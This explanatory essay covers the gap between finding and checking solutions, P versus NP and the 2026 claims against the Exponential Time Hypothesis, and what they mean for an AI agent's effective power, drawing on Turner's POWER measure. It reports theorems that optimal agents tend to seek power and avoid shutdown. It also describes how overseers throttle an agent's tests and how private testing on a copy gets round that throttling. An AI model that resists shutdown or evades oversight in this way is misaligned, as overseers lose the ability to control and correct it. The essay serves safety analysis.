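# Finding and Checking Solutions: How the Gap Between Them Affects What an AI Agent Can Do

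## What finding, checking and power mean

In computer science, finding a solution to a problem and checking a proposed solution are separate tasks, and one can take far more work than the other. A student who can't solve a differential equation can still check a classmate's solution by substituting it into the equation and seeing whether the two sides agree. John D. Cook's *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* collects several cases of this kind. The find-check gap is how much more work it takes to find a solution than to check one. In a reverse gap, producing something with a property takes less work than checking that it has the property. For example, anyone can write a program that eventually stops, but no procedure can tell for every program whether it will stop.

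Both gaps matter for AI agents, which are AI systems that choose their own actions in pursuit of a goal. An agent has limited computation for finding plans, so it may never find a good plan that exists. The people responsible for the agent have limits too, but their oversight (the checking of an AI system's outputs or behaviour by people or by other systems) can extend to work they could not have done themselves, if that work is easy to check. Cook similarly argues that generative AI's unreliability matters less when an answer is far easier to verify than to produce. That condition is important, and the most exact vocabulary for describing it comes from complexity theory, the branch of computer science that studies the resources computations need.

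### Search problems

A search problem is the task of producing a solution that passes a given test. Formally, it is a relation R between instances and solutions, where (x, y) belongs to R exactly when y is a valid solution for the instance x. Given x, the task is to produce one such y or report that none exists. A check is a procedure that accepts or rejects a proposed solution.

Subset sum is a convenient small example. Given a list of whole numbers and a target, a solution is a selection from the list that adds up to the target. The list might be 14, 23, 31, 38, 47, 52, 66, 71, 85, 93 and the target 207. Each of the ten numbers is either in the selection or out of it, so there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 subsets to try. Checking a proposed solution, such as 23, 47, 52 and 85, takes three additions (70, 122, 207), one comparison with the target, and confirming that all four numbers are on the list.

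Each number added to the list doubles the number of subsets but lengthens the check by at most one addition. With 100 numbers, the check takes at most 99 additions, but there are about 1.27 × 10³⁰ subsets. A computer trying a billion of them each second would need about 40 trillion years to try them all.

The 40 trillion years is only the time one bad method takes to find an answer. Suppose the 100 numbers are all below 100. Then no total can exceed 9,900, and a program can go through the list once, recording every total that the numbers so far can produce. That takes under a million steps. This method becomes impractical when the numbers are long. With 100 numbers of 30 digits each, the record of totals can grow about as large as the collection of subsets. Still, a large number of candidates doesn't prove that finding an answer takes a long time. Complexity theorist Lance Fortnow makes a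 similar point in *Respect the P v NP Problem* (2026), a post on Computational Complexity, the blog he shares with Bill Gasarch. He says that an efficient algorithm may do no searching at all.

### P, NP and certificates

Complexity theorists compare problems by how the computation they require grows with the length of the input, counted in symbols. In the official description of the P versus NP problem, Stephen Cook (2022) defines an algorithm's worst-case run time as the longest time it takes on any input of length n. The algorithm runs in polynomial time if, for some fixed k, this time is at most nᵏ + k for every n. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that some algorithm solves in polynomial time.

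For NP, Cook uses what he calls a checking relation. A yes-or-no problem belongs to NP if there is a relation R, itself checkable in polynomial time, and a fixed k such that

w is a yes-instance if and only if there is some y with |y| ≤ |w|ᵏ and R(w, y),

where |w| and |y| are the lengths of w and y. The string y is the certificate: extra information that lets someone check the claim quickly. "Does some selection from this list add up to 207?" is a problem in NP, and the selection 23, 47, 52, 85 is a certificate for the answer yes. The limit on the length of y is there for a reason, since nobody could check quickly a certificate that takes forever to read.

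Every problem in P is also in NP, because a checker that can solve the problem on its own can ignore the certificate. The P versus NP question is whether every problem in NP is also in P, meaning that every problem with quickly checkable yes answers also has a fast algorithm. The textbook *P, NP, and NP-Completeness* equivalently phrases the question as whether discovering a mathematical proof is harder than verifying one.

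P and NP contain yes-or-no problems, whereas an agent usually wants the solution itself. For many important problems this makes little difference, because a fast way to answer the yes-or-no question also gives a fast way to find a solution. The University of Oxford lecture slides *Search problems, and total search problems* (2022) show the standard argument for SAT, the problem of setting true-or-false variables so that a logical formula comes out true. Once an agent knows that the formula can come out true, it sets the first variable to false and checks whether that is still possible. If not, it switches the variable to true. It then does the same for each remaining variable. The same idea works for subset sum. Once the agent knows that the full list contains a solution, it goes through the numbers in turn, removing each one if the target can still be reached with the others left on the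 list. The numbers that remain at the end are a solution.

### "Some plan works" and "no plan works"

The definition of NP requires a short certificate only when the answer is yes. If a selection adds up to 207, showing it proves that one exists. The claim that no such selection exists covers all 1,024 subsets, so trying 900 of them without success doesn't prove it.

Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?* describes the same situation for delivery routes. Finding a round trip within a distance budget proves that one exists. But if the budget is one unit below the length of the best route found so far, failing to find a shorter route does not formally prove that none exists.

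A "no" answer can have a short certificate in particular cases. If every number on the list above is doubled and the target stays at 207, no subset can work, because a sum of even numbers is even and 207 is odd. John D. Cook mentions whole families of problems where similar certificates are available. In linear programming (optimising a quantity under linear constraints), the solver can produce a certificate that no better solution exists, so a phone might check an answer that took a large computer to find. Nobody has a form of short certificate that works for every no-instance of every problem in NP. If P equals NP, this isn't a problem, since a fast algorithm would give both yes and no answers. Otherwise, it's an open question whether such certificates exist.

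An agent or an overseer needs only one example to establish that "some plan works". "No plan works", "this program has no flaw" and "nobody can break this code" are claims about everything that somebody might try, so anyone who relies on them needs an argument that covers every possible attempt.

### Why checking seems easier than finding

Within NP, checking a solution is never harder than finding one, at least by the coarse measure of polynomial time. This is because NP includes only problems whose solutions are easy to check, so the pattern within NP isn't evidence that checking is generally easier than finding. Many tasks outside NP have no fast check at all.

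An easy check also doesn't show that a solution is hard to find. The standard example is testing whether a number is prime. MIT Technology Review's *The 50-year-old problem that eludes theoretical computer science* (2021) recounts that mathematicians had known since the mid-1970s that this problem was in NP, but a proof that it was in P came only in 2002. A gap between finding and checking had seemed possible for a quarter of a century, until the proof showed that there was none of the kind that P versus NP is about.

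### P versus NP on 4 December 2026

Whether P equals NP was still an open question on 4 December 2026. Fortnow treated it as open the day before in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), on the Computational Complexity blog. The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026), dated 4 December, discusses recent claims about two other prize problems, the Riemann hypothesis and the Navier–Stokes equations, but mentions no solution to P versus NP.

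Most specialists expect that P ≠ NP. Fortnow's reason is that P = NP would require an algorithm that solves every NP problem in polynomial time, even when there is hardly any structure to exploit. His example is finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. Checking a proposed group means looking up 44,850 pairs, but he says nobody knows a way to find such a group that is significantly faster than going through the possible groups. The general version of this problem is NP-complete, as are tens of thousands of others. A polynomial-time algorithm for any NP-complete problem would give one for every problem in NP.

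Proving P ≠ NP is different, because P ≠ NP is itself a claim that nothing works. In his earlier post on Computational Complexity, Fortnow describes a deliberately silly algorithm from Gasarch. It represents the friendships as a matrix, computes the matrix's eigenvalues (certain numbers characteristic of it), and announces a group of size k if two eigenvalues in prime-numbered positions differ by more than 1/k. The algorithm doesn't work, but a proof that P ≠ NP has to rule it out, along with infinitely many others that may have no visible connection with friendship.

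AI systems produced several results near this question in the autumn of 2026, and none of them answers it. Eurasia Review covers two:

- In October OpenAI and Anthropic announced faster algorithms for 3-SAT, an NP-complete version of SAT, which would refute the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely used assumption about how fast the cost of its worst cases must grow. On 19 November the University of California San Diego described an independent examination of the claims, still under way.
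- On 23 November both companies released claimed proofs that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP. The proofs come with versions for Lean, a program that checks mathematical deductions, but the separation concerns a different computational task and would leave P versus NP open even if it survives all scrutiny.

A further claim surfaced on 4 December. Outside researchers noticed it in an OpenAI manuscript of 24 November on matrix multiplication, according to Infobae's *Una IA de OpenAI resolvió sin darse cuenta un problema de informática* (2026), which relays a report in New Scientist. The claim is that any Boolean circuit (a network of logic gates) that decides whether a list contains duplicates must have more gates than any fixed multiple of the list's length, n, once the list is long enough. Fakti's *OpenAI model solves 50-year-old computer science problem* gives the bound as n(log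 n)ᵃ for some positive constant a, and reports that the result had not been peer reviewed or fully formally verified. If the result holds up, it settles a problem that had been open for about fifty years, but it does not come close to proving P ≠ NP. Proving that through circuit size requires a bound above every polynomial, and this one is barely above n. The duplicates problem is also in P, because a computer can solve it quickly by sorting the list.

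Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, puts his confidence in P ≠ NP at 96%, having lowered it from 97% to 95% after the 3-SAT claims and raised it a point after VP ≠ VNP. Opinions differ more on the chance of a proof. Aaronson declines to guess a date. Or Zamir of Tel Aviv University, one of the researchers who spotted the circuit bound, told New Scientist that if the probability of a resolution had been 1% the day before, perhaps it was now 5%. Fortnow expects no proof in his lifetime "by man or machine". Patrick, a commenter under his December post, objects that the Kepler conjecture on packing spheres also required ruling out every possible arrangement, and mathematicians did prove it. The objection seems right within limits. Fortnow's argument shows that nobody has a workable approach today, not that nobody will find one soon.

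### Worst cases and typical cases

Even a proof that settled whether P equals NP would tell us only a limited amount about what a particular agent can do. Computational Complexity notes that P could equal NP through an algorithm too slow for anyone to use, and that P ≠ NP could be true while existing solvers work perfectly well on the problems people care about. In the Facebook example, if the group size is fixed at 300, trying every group among n users takes roughly n³⁰⁰ steps, which is polynomial but far too slow to be practical. The NP-complete version lets the group size vary with the instance.

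Worst-case hardness also leaves room for many instances to be easy, because it requires only that some be hard. P ≠ NP would mean that every polynomial-time algorithm for an NP-complete problem fails on some instances, but those instances could be rare in practice. Average-case hardness is the stronger property that typical randomly drawn instances are hard. The survey *Average-Case Complexity* defines "typical" relative to a particular distribution of inputs. For example, keeping a record of totals quickly solves subset sum for 100 random numbers below 100, but the method is useless for 100 random numbers of 30 digits. A claim that subset sum is "hard on average" therefore needs to specify how the numbers are drawn.

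The survey also describes the relation between the two notions for NP problems in general as unresolved. Nobody has shown that if P ≠ NP, then some problem in NP must be hard on typical instances. The instances of a hard problem that an agent ordinarily encounters may therefore be easy, but the agent can't rely on this when an opponent picks the instances.

### When a plan is a certificate

A plan can serve as a certificate that an agent can reach a goal only if the agent has a model of the world, which gives the next state for each state and action, and a test for whether the goal holds. The agent can then check the plan mechanically by applying its actions in order from the present state and testing whether the goal holds at the end. If the plan is short and each step of the model takes little computation, "is there a plan that reaches the goal?" has the same form as "is there a selection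 that adds up to 207?".

Without such a model, the agent can check a list of actions only by carrying it out. That may be acceptable for rearranging furniture, but it's a poor way to check a plan that the agent can carry out only once.

When a solution is checked against a model, the certificate shows only that it works in the model. A route that passes every test on the map can still be blocked by a closed bridge. Eurasia Review recommends supplementing the output of routing software with real-world checks on road closures, delivery windows and other conditions that the mathematics may leave out. Opponents cause a separate problem. In chess, a single sequence of moves certifies very little, because the other player need not cooperate. "White can force a win" means that some first move works whatever Black replies, so it includes the claim that no defence works for Black. A full answer to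 every possible defence may be far too long to write down.

Power in principle is how well an agent would do, averaged over many goals, if it always followed the best available plan, whether or not it could find that plan. Effective power is the same average when the agent uses only the plans it can find with its own computation and knowledge.

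## A prisoner before a firing squad: options that exist but cannot be found

In a talk on 28 June 2020, Alex Turner, then a graduate student at Oregon State University, gave an example in which power in principle and effective power differ greatly. A person stands in front of a dozen soldiers who are about to shoot, and looks helpless to anyone watching. But human brains aren't secure systems, and Turner thought there was probably some strange series of twitches that would incapacitate every soldier who saw it. If so, the best available plan for almost any goal is to make those twitches and then pursue the goal. Judged by that plan, the person still has a lot of power.

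Nobody knows whether such twitches exist. Flashing lights can set off seizures in people with photosensitive epilepsy, which is some evidence that the sight of something can disable a brain, but only weak evidence that a twitch could disable twelve soldiers at once. The example works whether or not the twitches exist, because it is an objection to any measure of power that would count them if they did.

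### The POWER formula

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, define a measure of this kind for Markov decision processes, which are simple models of an agent acting in a world. The model has a finite list of states and a finite list of actions, and for each state and action it gives the probabilities of the next state. A policy assigns an action to every state. A reward function R, which represents a goal, assigns a number to every state. The formula is

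POWER_D(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E_{R∼D}[V*_R(s, γ) − R(s)]

- s is the agent's present state.
- γ, a number between 0 and 1, is the discount rate. A reward t steps from now counts for γᵗ times its face value.
- D is a probability distribution over reward functions, and E_{R∼D} is the average over goals drawn from it.
- V*_R(s, γ) is the largest discounted total of reward that any policy can collect from s when the goal is R.
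- R(s) is the reward for being in s already. The formula subtracts it because the agent has no control over where it starts.
- (1 − γ)/γ turns the total into an average per step. The weights on future steps, γ + γ² + γ³ and so on, add up to γ/(1 − γ), and this factor cancels that sum.

Suppose the reward of each state is an independent random number, uniform between 0 and 1. An agent stuck in one state forever has POWER 1/2, the average of one such number. An agent that can settle in either of two states has POWER 2/3, because it can pick the better one, and the larger of two such numbers averages 2/3. If the agent can stay where it is or visit a second state but can't remain there, it can collect the second state's reward only every other step, so its POWER is about 7/12 when γ is close to 1. An agent that can reach any of k states in one step and stay there has POWER k/(k + 1).

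The firing squad example causes trouble because V* is the value of the best policy, however hard that policy would be to find. Turner gave a more everyday version on AXRP, a podcast about AI safety research. Some policy buys the winning lottery ticket, but it seems wrong to say that you have the power to win the lottery.

### Averaging what an algorithm achieves

In the 2020 talk, Turner proposed measuring power by how well a particular algorithm performs, rather than by the best possible performance. A learning algorithm about as capable as a human receives the history of observations so far and a goal, and produces a policy for that goal. The algorithm's power in that situation is how well its policies do, averaged over many goals. The twitches no longer count, because no human-level algorithm would come up with them.

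An appendix by Turner and colleagues has a formal version. A function pol takes a goal and a discount rate and returns the best policy that the agent knows about. For γ below 1, the new measure is

POWER^pol_D(s, γ) = (1 − γ) × E[V_R^{pol(R,γ)}(s′, γ)]

where s′ is the state after the agent's first action and V_R^{pol(R,γ)} is the value of the policy that the agent actually has. If pol always returns an optimal policy, the new measure equals the old one.

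The illustration is a tiny world where the number of possible actions is a 1 followed by ten billion zeros. At the start, half of the actions lead left and half lead right. On the left, half lead to one final state and half to another. On the right, one action leads to a third final state, one leads to a fourth, and all the rest lead to a fifth. An agent that explores at random soon learns to reach both final states on the left and the fifth on the right, but it will practically never find the third or the fourth.

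With uniform random rewards and γ = 1, an agent that knows nothing and acts at random scores 1/2 from the start. The explorer can choose the best of three endings and scores 3/4. An agent that knows the whole world can choose among five and scores 5/6. POWER is higher on the right side, which has three endings, at 3/4 against 2/3 for the left. But the explorer has more effective power on the left, because it can reach only one ending on the right, which is worth 1/2 on average.

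### Too many options, or no way to test them

The prisoner has two problems. First, there are far too many possible movements to search. If the prisoner could tense or relax each of 20 muscles ten times a second, two seconds would allow 2⁴⁰⁰ different sequences, about 2.6 × 10¹²⁰. Second, the prisoner can test a sequence only by performing it, and the soldiers will shoot if it fails.

Each problem can occur without the other. A prisoner facing two closed doors, one to the street and one to the soldiers, has only two plans to consider. Without a clue about the doors, the chance of choosing correctly is 1/2, and a faster computer wouldn't improve it. A prisoner with an accurate simulation of the soldiers' brains could test movements safely for as long as time allowed, and the only difficulty would be the number of possible movements. That difficulty might be smaller than it looks, because the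 simulation could show how each small change in the movements affects the brain, and machine-learning methods use this sort of information to adjust millions of numbers together.

Suppose a cell door has 40 switches, each up or down, and opens for only one combination, which the jailer chose at random. There are 2⁴⁰ possible combinations, or about 1.1 trillion.

| Length of code | What the prisoner learns from a test | Rate of testing | Outcome |
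|---|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | Whether the door opens | A single try | Success with probability about 9 in 10 trillion |
| 40 bits | Whether the door opens | One every ten seconds, by hand | About 350,000 years to try every code |
| 40 bits | Whether the door opens | A million a second | About 12.7 days to try every code |
| 40 bits | Whether one chosen switch is right | Any | About 40 tests |
| 80 bits | Whether the door opens | A million a second | About 38 billion years to try every code |
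| 80 bits | Whether one chosen switch is right | Any | About 80 tests |

Doubling the length of the code increases the search time from under two weeks to more than twice the age of the universe. If the prisoner can test the switches one at a time, doubling the length only doubles the work, because learning that one switch is wrong eliminates half of the remaining settings. Learning only that the whole code failed eliminates one setting out of a trillion.

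To express this as effective power, suppose the prisoner has many equally likely goals, all outside the cell and achievable once the door is open. Power in principle is then 1, because the best plan sets the switches correctly on the first try. Effective power is the probability of getting the door open in time. With r private tests a second for T seconds on an n-bit code, this is rT/2ⁿ, up to a maximum of 1. At a million tests a second on the 40-bit lock, effective power is 0.33% after an hour and reaches 50% after about 6.4 days.

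The formula assumes that failed tries have no consequences. If guards hear one failed try in a hundred and then stop the attempt, the prisoner gets about a hundred tries on average. The overall chance of escape is then about 9 in 100 billion, and working faster doesn't raise it. A limit on tries also protects bank cards. A four-digit PIN has only 10,000 possibilities, which a computer making a million tests a second would exhaust in a hundredth of a second. But if the bank blocks the card after three wrong entries, a thief who guesses at random succeeds 3 times in 10,000.

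It also matters how soon the prisoner learns that a code has failed. If the door took a day to respond and the prisoner waited for each response before entering the next code, trying every code would take about 3 billion years.

The people who oversee an AI agent can therefore reduce its effective power without removing any of its options. They can slow down its tests, withhold partial results, or count its failures and step in after a few. These measures stop working if the agent can test privately. An agent with its own copy of the system it is trying to get into can make all its mistakes on the copy, so the overseers see only the attempt that works. Language models that generate many candidate answers and test each one also benefit when private tests take little compute.

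### Why the formal model hides the cost of planning

When a Markov decision process lists every state, standard methods such as linear programming can find an optimal policy in time polynomial in the number of states and actions. The assumption of optimality looks harmless here because running time is measured against the full list of states, which can be far longer than a description of the same problem. A table of the cell door's states would need more than a trillion rows, but one page is enough to describe its 40 switches, the action that flips each switch, and the rule for when the door opens. In general, k yes-or-no facts about the world give 2ᵏ states, so a method whose running time is polynomial in the number of states can take time exponential in the length of the description.

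Tom Bylander proved in 1994 that deciding whether any plan reaches the goal is PSPACE-complete when the input is a compact description of this kind. This holds even if every action has at most two preconditions and two effects. PSPACE is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve using memory polynomial in the length of the input, however long it takes. "Complete" means the same as in "NP-complete", with PSPACE in place of NP. PSPACE contains NP. Most specialists expect it to be larger, but nobody has proved this.

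Planning can go beyond NP because plans can be very long. In the Towers of Hanoi puzzle, the player moves a stack of discs between three pegs, one disc at a time, never placing a larger disc on a smaller one. The rules take a few lines, but the shortest solution for 40 discs has 2⁴⁰ − 1 moves, over a trillion. Written out move by move, that plan is too long to serve as a quickly checkable certificate. If the agent considers only plans whose length is polynomial in the length of the description, and each action has a predictable result, the problem is in NP.

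Bylander's theorem concerns the worst case, and many planning problems with a trillion states are easy. Opening the cell door is easy if the description includes the code. But if the description is instead a diagram of a logic circuit that opens the door for only one input, finding that input is a version of SAT. The claimed 3-SAT algorithms of October 2026 would therefore affect how the computation needed for the hardest such circuits grows with their size.

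The prisoner is ignorant for a different reason in each description. If the prisoner has no information about the code, even an ideal reasoner would have to guess, and a model that includes the agent's uncertainty will correctly assign the prisoner little power. A prisoner with the circuit diagram has all the relevant facts and lacks only the computation needed to derive the code. An ideal reasoner would know the code at once, so any measure that assumes ideal reasoning gives this prisoner full power.

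Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP, put a similar case to Turner. An agent that wants to calculate as many digits of pi as possible would seem to need many computers, yet the optimal policy is to write down the correct digits. Turner attributed part of the problem to the formalism's failure to deal with an agent that thinks about its own thinking. He agreed that average optimal value hides some of what people ordinarily mean by power.

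### Searching with a check and no insight

Leonid Levin published a search method in 1973 that serves as a benchmark for an agent that can check solutions but knows nothing about how to find them. The agent runs every possible program side by side and checks whatever each one outputs. A program ℓ bits long gets a 2^−ℓ share of the computing time, so shorter programs get more. If producing a solution with some ℓ-bit program and checking it takes t steps in total, the search succeeds within roughly 2^ℓ × t steps.

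For any given program, the factor 2^ℓ stays the same however large the problem instance is. Complexity theory usually ignores constant factors, so by its standards Levin's search is as fast as the best possible algorithm whenever a solution exists. If P equals NP, it already finds solutions in polynomial time for every search problem with a polynomial-time check, even if nobody ever identifies the program that produces them. In practice, the constant is far too large. A 1,000-bit program, about 125 characters of text, has a factor of 2¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰¹.

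Levin's search opens the cell door quickly only if the code has a pattern. Suppose the correct code alternates between up and down, and a 20-bit program can print it and have it checked in 1,000 steps. The search then needs about a billion steps, which take a computer a few seconds. But almost all random 40-bit codes have no description much shorter than 40 bits, so for them the search is no better than trying the codes in order, and probably worse. The search doesn't help the prisoner before the firing squad, who can't check a program's output without performing it.

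Knowledge lets an agent try the promising candidates first. If the prisoner learns that the jailer always encodes a date from the past hundred years, about 36,500 settings are left to try. At one every ten seconds, that takes about four days, compared with 350,000 years to try every possible setting.

The essay *Three Notions of "Power"* gives an example in which knowledge mattered more than resources. During a smallpox epidemic in 1774, the English farmer Benjamin Jesty infected his wife and children with cowpox, a milder disease, because he knew that milkmaids who had caught it didn't get smallpox. Louis XV of France died of smallpox the same year, despite his wealth and authority. The example slightly overstates the point, since doctors at the time could already inoculate people with smallpox itself, though this was riskier than using cowpox.

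The essay explains that money couldn't solve the problem because most buyers couldn't tell the real method of immunising people, insofar as anyone knew it, from the many fakes. A king could pay for any number of proposed remedies and still have no way to check them. Jesty had something close to a check, because the milkmaids had in effect already tested the method for him. A reader of the essay objected that cheap artificial intelligence will make the necessary insights plentiful. It would make proposed remedies plentiful, but a buyer who couldn't tell which of them work would be in much the same position as the king.

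### Which plans, which goals, and when

After the 2020 talk, Ben Pace asked how anyone could define which plans a human can find, since so much depended on the notion of "attainability". Turner suggested limiting the algorithm by giving it only a certain amount of history to learn from or by stopping its search after a certain time. He said he didn't have clean answers yet.

These limits make effective power precise, but only relative to a named algorithm and a budget. We also have to fix the algorithm first and then average over the locks it might face. Otherwise every lock would count as easy, because for any particular lock there is a program that prints its code.

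A listener who goes by habryka asked about the distribution over goals. He said that if you sampled only strange goals that favour being unable to do things, the agent would want to shut itself off, and power-seeking would disappear. Turner answered that in a world with finitely many states, you can draw each state's reward independently from the same distribution, which treats all states alike. But there are infinitely many utility functions in general, and he had no equally neutral distribution to offer for them.

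Turner and colleagues have a more general reply. They start with any distribution over goals and consider all the ways of reshuffling which states get which rewards. If one state offers at least the same options as another, up to relabelling, then at least as many of the reshuffled distributions give the first state more POWER than the second as give it less. This is a claim about most goals, and individual goals can be exceptions. For example, an agent rewarded only for being shut down has the most POWER when it is shut down.

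*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) gives less reason to expect that a single number can measure power. It considers a measure that averages, over all possible events, the highest probability that the agent can give to each event. It argues that power is "incomplete", meaning that some pairs of situations have no fixed ranking. In its example, a random agent is almost certain to choose the first situation under one distribution over goals, and the second under another. Effective power also depends on goals, since the code to the cell door doesn't help a prisoner whose goals are all inside the cell.

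Rob Miles asked how power could change over time, since a person in a box who can think of a good plan for getting out seems to already have the power they would have outside. Turner called this the big issue with optimal value. An agent with consistent beliefs can't expect its power to rise on average, because it has already taken the possible good news into account. If there's an even chance that a guard will reveal the code tomorrow, the prisoner's power today is already about 1/2, and tomorrow it will go to 1 or to nearly 0. But if getting out is too hard for the prisoner, or the prisoner thinks it is, and somebody lets them out, their power does go up.

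An agent's effective power can also rise without new information. A prisoner who works out the code from the circuit diagram goes from almost no chance of escape to near certainty, though nothing outside the prisoner's head has changed. If an overseer measures an agent's power and then gives the agent more time to think, the measurement may be out of date.

Power in principle also behaves oddly when there are other agents. Turner pointed out on AXRP that if two people both play chess badly, each has a perfect reply to the other's way of playing, so each has the power to win with certainty even though only one of them can win. He and Jacob Stavrianos studied games in which the players' payoffs add up to a constant. They found that the players' powers add up to more than that constant unless each player is already playing a best response to the others, and that the surplus disappears as the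 players improve.

### Theorems about optimal agents

Turner and colleagues used POWER mainly to prove theorems about what optimal agents tend to do, such as keeping their options open and avoiding shutdown. They acknowledged that trained policies in complicated environments are rarely optimal. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, a later paper by Turner and Tadepalli, covers decision procedures ranging from optimal to random, because trained agents need not be even approximately optimal. Its results depend on how easily a change of goal redirects an agent's choices. This property helps predict what agents tend to choose, but an agent with a tendency to seek power may still be unable to find a plan for getting it. Turner said on AXRP that an agent won't seek power if the plans for doing so are not "cognitively accessible" to it.

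Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, criticises the original theorems, but mostly on other grounds. He notes that many arguments for power-seeking assume that artificial agents are well modelled as having and optimising goals, an assumption that may not be obvious. He then sets the issue aside and argues about which goals agents are likely to have, so his criticism does not address the problem of the unfindable plan. Turner has since conceded more on this point. He wrote that he had been very wrong to reject the view that it is misguided to think about optimal policies at all, though he still thinks the theorems show something interesting about utility functions inside a planner.

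### Measures that include bounded rationality

Some later measures still assume unlimited computation. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) considers a person who receives messages from an AI adviser, and defines the person's power as the value they can guarantee no matter what the adviser sends. This accounts for manipulation, but the guarantee comes from the best available policy, whether or not the person could find it.

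In *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, Heitzig and Potham (2025) build human limits into their measure of power. They want to design AI systems that increase people's power, so they need to know what people can actually do with their options. They model a person as acting partly from habit and partly by weighing up actions, with a rationality parameter β that sets how strongly the person prefers better actions. Power is then roughly the number of goals this imperfect person could reliably reach, on a logarithmic scale.

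The newer version, by Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, accepts any model of how a person behaves when pursuing a given goal. For each possible goal g, C_g is the probability that the person attains it, with a discount for delay. The person's power in bits is

I = log₂ Σ_g C_g^ζ

where ζ is greater than 1 and the suggested value is 2. Squaring the probabilities rewards reliability. A choice between two certain outcomes is worth one bit, since 1² + 1² = 2. A choice between two coin tosses, which gives each of four outcomes a probability of 1/2, is worth nothing, since 4 × (1/2)² = 1 and log₂ 1 = 0.

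Suppose the prisoner has 1,024 possible goals. Being in the cell satisfies one, and the other 1,023 require getting out. If we ignore the discount for delay, an open door gives the prisoner exactly 10 bits of power. A 50% chance of opening the lock gives about 8 bits, an hour of testing a million codes a second gives about 0.02, and a single blind try gives practically none. This last result matches the ordinary judgement that the prisoner is powerless, unlike the result from POWER.

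The result depends on how accurately the person is modelled, and the 2025 model fits search problems poorly. In its deliberate part, the probability of an action is proportional to e^{βQ}, where Q is the value of the action. On the cell door, Q is 1 for the right code and 0 for every other. With β = 30, the modelled person chooses the right code out of 1.1 trillion about 91% of the time, despite having no information about it. The model represents people who make random mistakes about values they can more or less see, but a person facing the lock or the firing squad cannot see the values at all. Heitzig and Potham allow β to depend on the situation and the goal, so a modeller could set it close to zero for locks. The modeller would first have to know which situations are like locks, which is Ben Pace's question.

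## 3-SAT and a 24,978-city tour: how far worst-case hardness limits an agent

The prisoner with the circuit diagram lacked only the computation to work out the code. Some instances of problems like this may need more computation than any agent will ever have. Complexity theorists have mainly used the problem 3-SAT to study how much computation the worst instances need.

### 3-SAT and the Exponential Time Hypothesis

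A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses about n true-or-false variables. Each clause joins at most three variables or their negations with "or", as in "x₁ or not x₂ or x₃". The task is to find values that make every clause true. Anyone can check proposed values by reading through the list once. Trying every combination takes about 2ⁿ steps. The fastest methods known before October 2026 took about 1.307ⁿ steps in the worst case, so 100 variables took them about as many steps as brute force needs for 39.

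Those methods reduced the base of the exponential, but the exponent still grew in proportion to n. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi conjectured that no method could avoid this growth. Under their Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), there is a constant ε > 0 such that no algorithm solves 3-SAT in O(2^{εn}) time. This is a stronger claim than P ≠ NP. A 3-SAT algorithm that took 2^√n steps would refute ETH but not P ≠ NP, because 2^√n eventually outgrows every polynomial.

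Nobody ever proved ETH, but Anthropic estimates that more than 800 papers assumed it, according to GeekWeek's *Sztuczna inteligencja obaliła słynną hipotezę. Matematycy łapią się za głowy*. The proven limits are far weaker. Fortnow remarks on Computational Complexity that researchers can't yet rule out even a quadratic-time algorithm for SAT. So anyone who said that an AI agent could never solve large, hard 3-SAT instances was relying on a conjecture.

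### The claims of 26 October 2026

On 26 October 2026 OpenAI announced that one of its models had refuted ETH, and Anthropic announced the same a few hours later. Both companies date their proofs to 16 October. As Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, describe the two algorithms, each counts the satisfying assignments of a formula with at most k variables per clause, for any fixed k, in time

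2^{O(n log log n / √(log n))}.

A count above zero means that a solution exists, so counting also answers the yes-or-no question. The fraction log log n / √(log n) shrinks towards zero as n grows, so the exponent eventually drops below εn for every positive ε. OpenAI's algorithm makes no random choices and needs only polynomial memory, according to UA.News' *OpenAI presents three claimed scientific results*.

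OpenAI's paper has two methods. *Limits and Constants of OpenAI's Claimed ETH Refutation* (Dias and Lima, 2026) explains the one with the slightly weaker bound through a small example with two clauses, "x₁ or x₂" and "x₂ or x₃". Five of the eight possible assignments satisfy both. An algorithm can't get this number by counting the satisfying assignments for each clause separately and multiplying, because the clauses share x₂.

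The method scores each clause with a polynomial that equals 1 when the clause is true and 0 when it is false. Multiplying the scores for each assignment and adding the products over all assignments gives the number of solutions. The method then replaces x₂ in the second clause with (1 − T)x₂ + Tx₃, where T is an adjustable number. The total is now 5 − 2T. At T = 1, the second clause contains only x₃, so the formula splits into independent parts with 3 solutions and 1 solution, and the total is 3 × 1 = 3. The slope there is −2, so the total at T = 0, where the formula is the original one, is 3 + 2 = 5.

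In a large formula the total is a polynomial of high degree, so the algorithm needs its value and several rates of change at a number of settings of T. The rates of change take a long time to compute, because the formula splits exactly at the chosen setting but not at nearby ones. Most of the proof is about keeping that time below 2ⁿ.

Both companies also released proofs in Lean. According to Root.cz's *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času*, OpenAI's Lean proof covers a slightly weaker time bound than its paper, but one that still refutes ETH. Anthropic's Lean proof includes the counting algorithm in enough detail that another researcher could calculate from its lemmas how large a formula must be before the algorithm helps.

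Impagliazzo, Paturi and Ryan Williams of MIT, who had publicly doubted ETH for years, are organising an independent review. Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial* reports that they asked OpenAI for all its raw data and wrote that their participation should not be taken as certification. OpenAI agreed to publish the data and pay for a conference. Its own mathematical advisory panel had recommended against giving selected people early access to results, partly because a company can use their reputations to gain credibility. Eurasia Review mentions a preprint that Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass posted on 25 November with another argument against ETH.

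Among specialists, Brunner and colleagues write that ETH is false, while Dias and Lima assume OpenAI's proofs are correct without assessing them. Two different algorithms with formal proofs, plus a third argument, make it unlikely that ETH is true, but as of early December 2026 the reviewers had not announced a verdict.

### How large a formula must be before the new algorithms help

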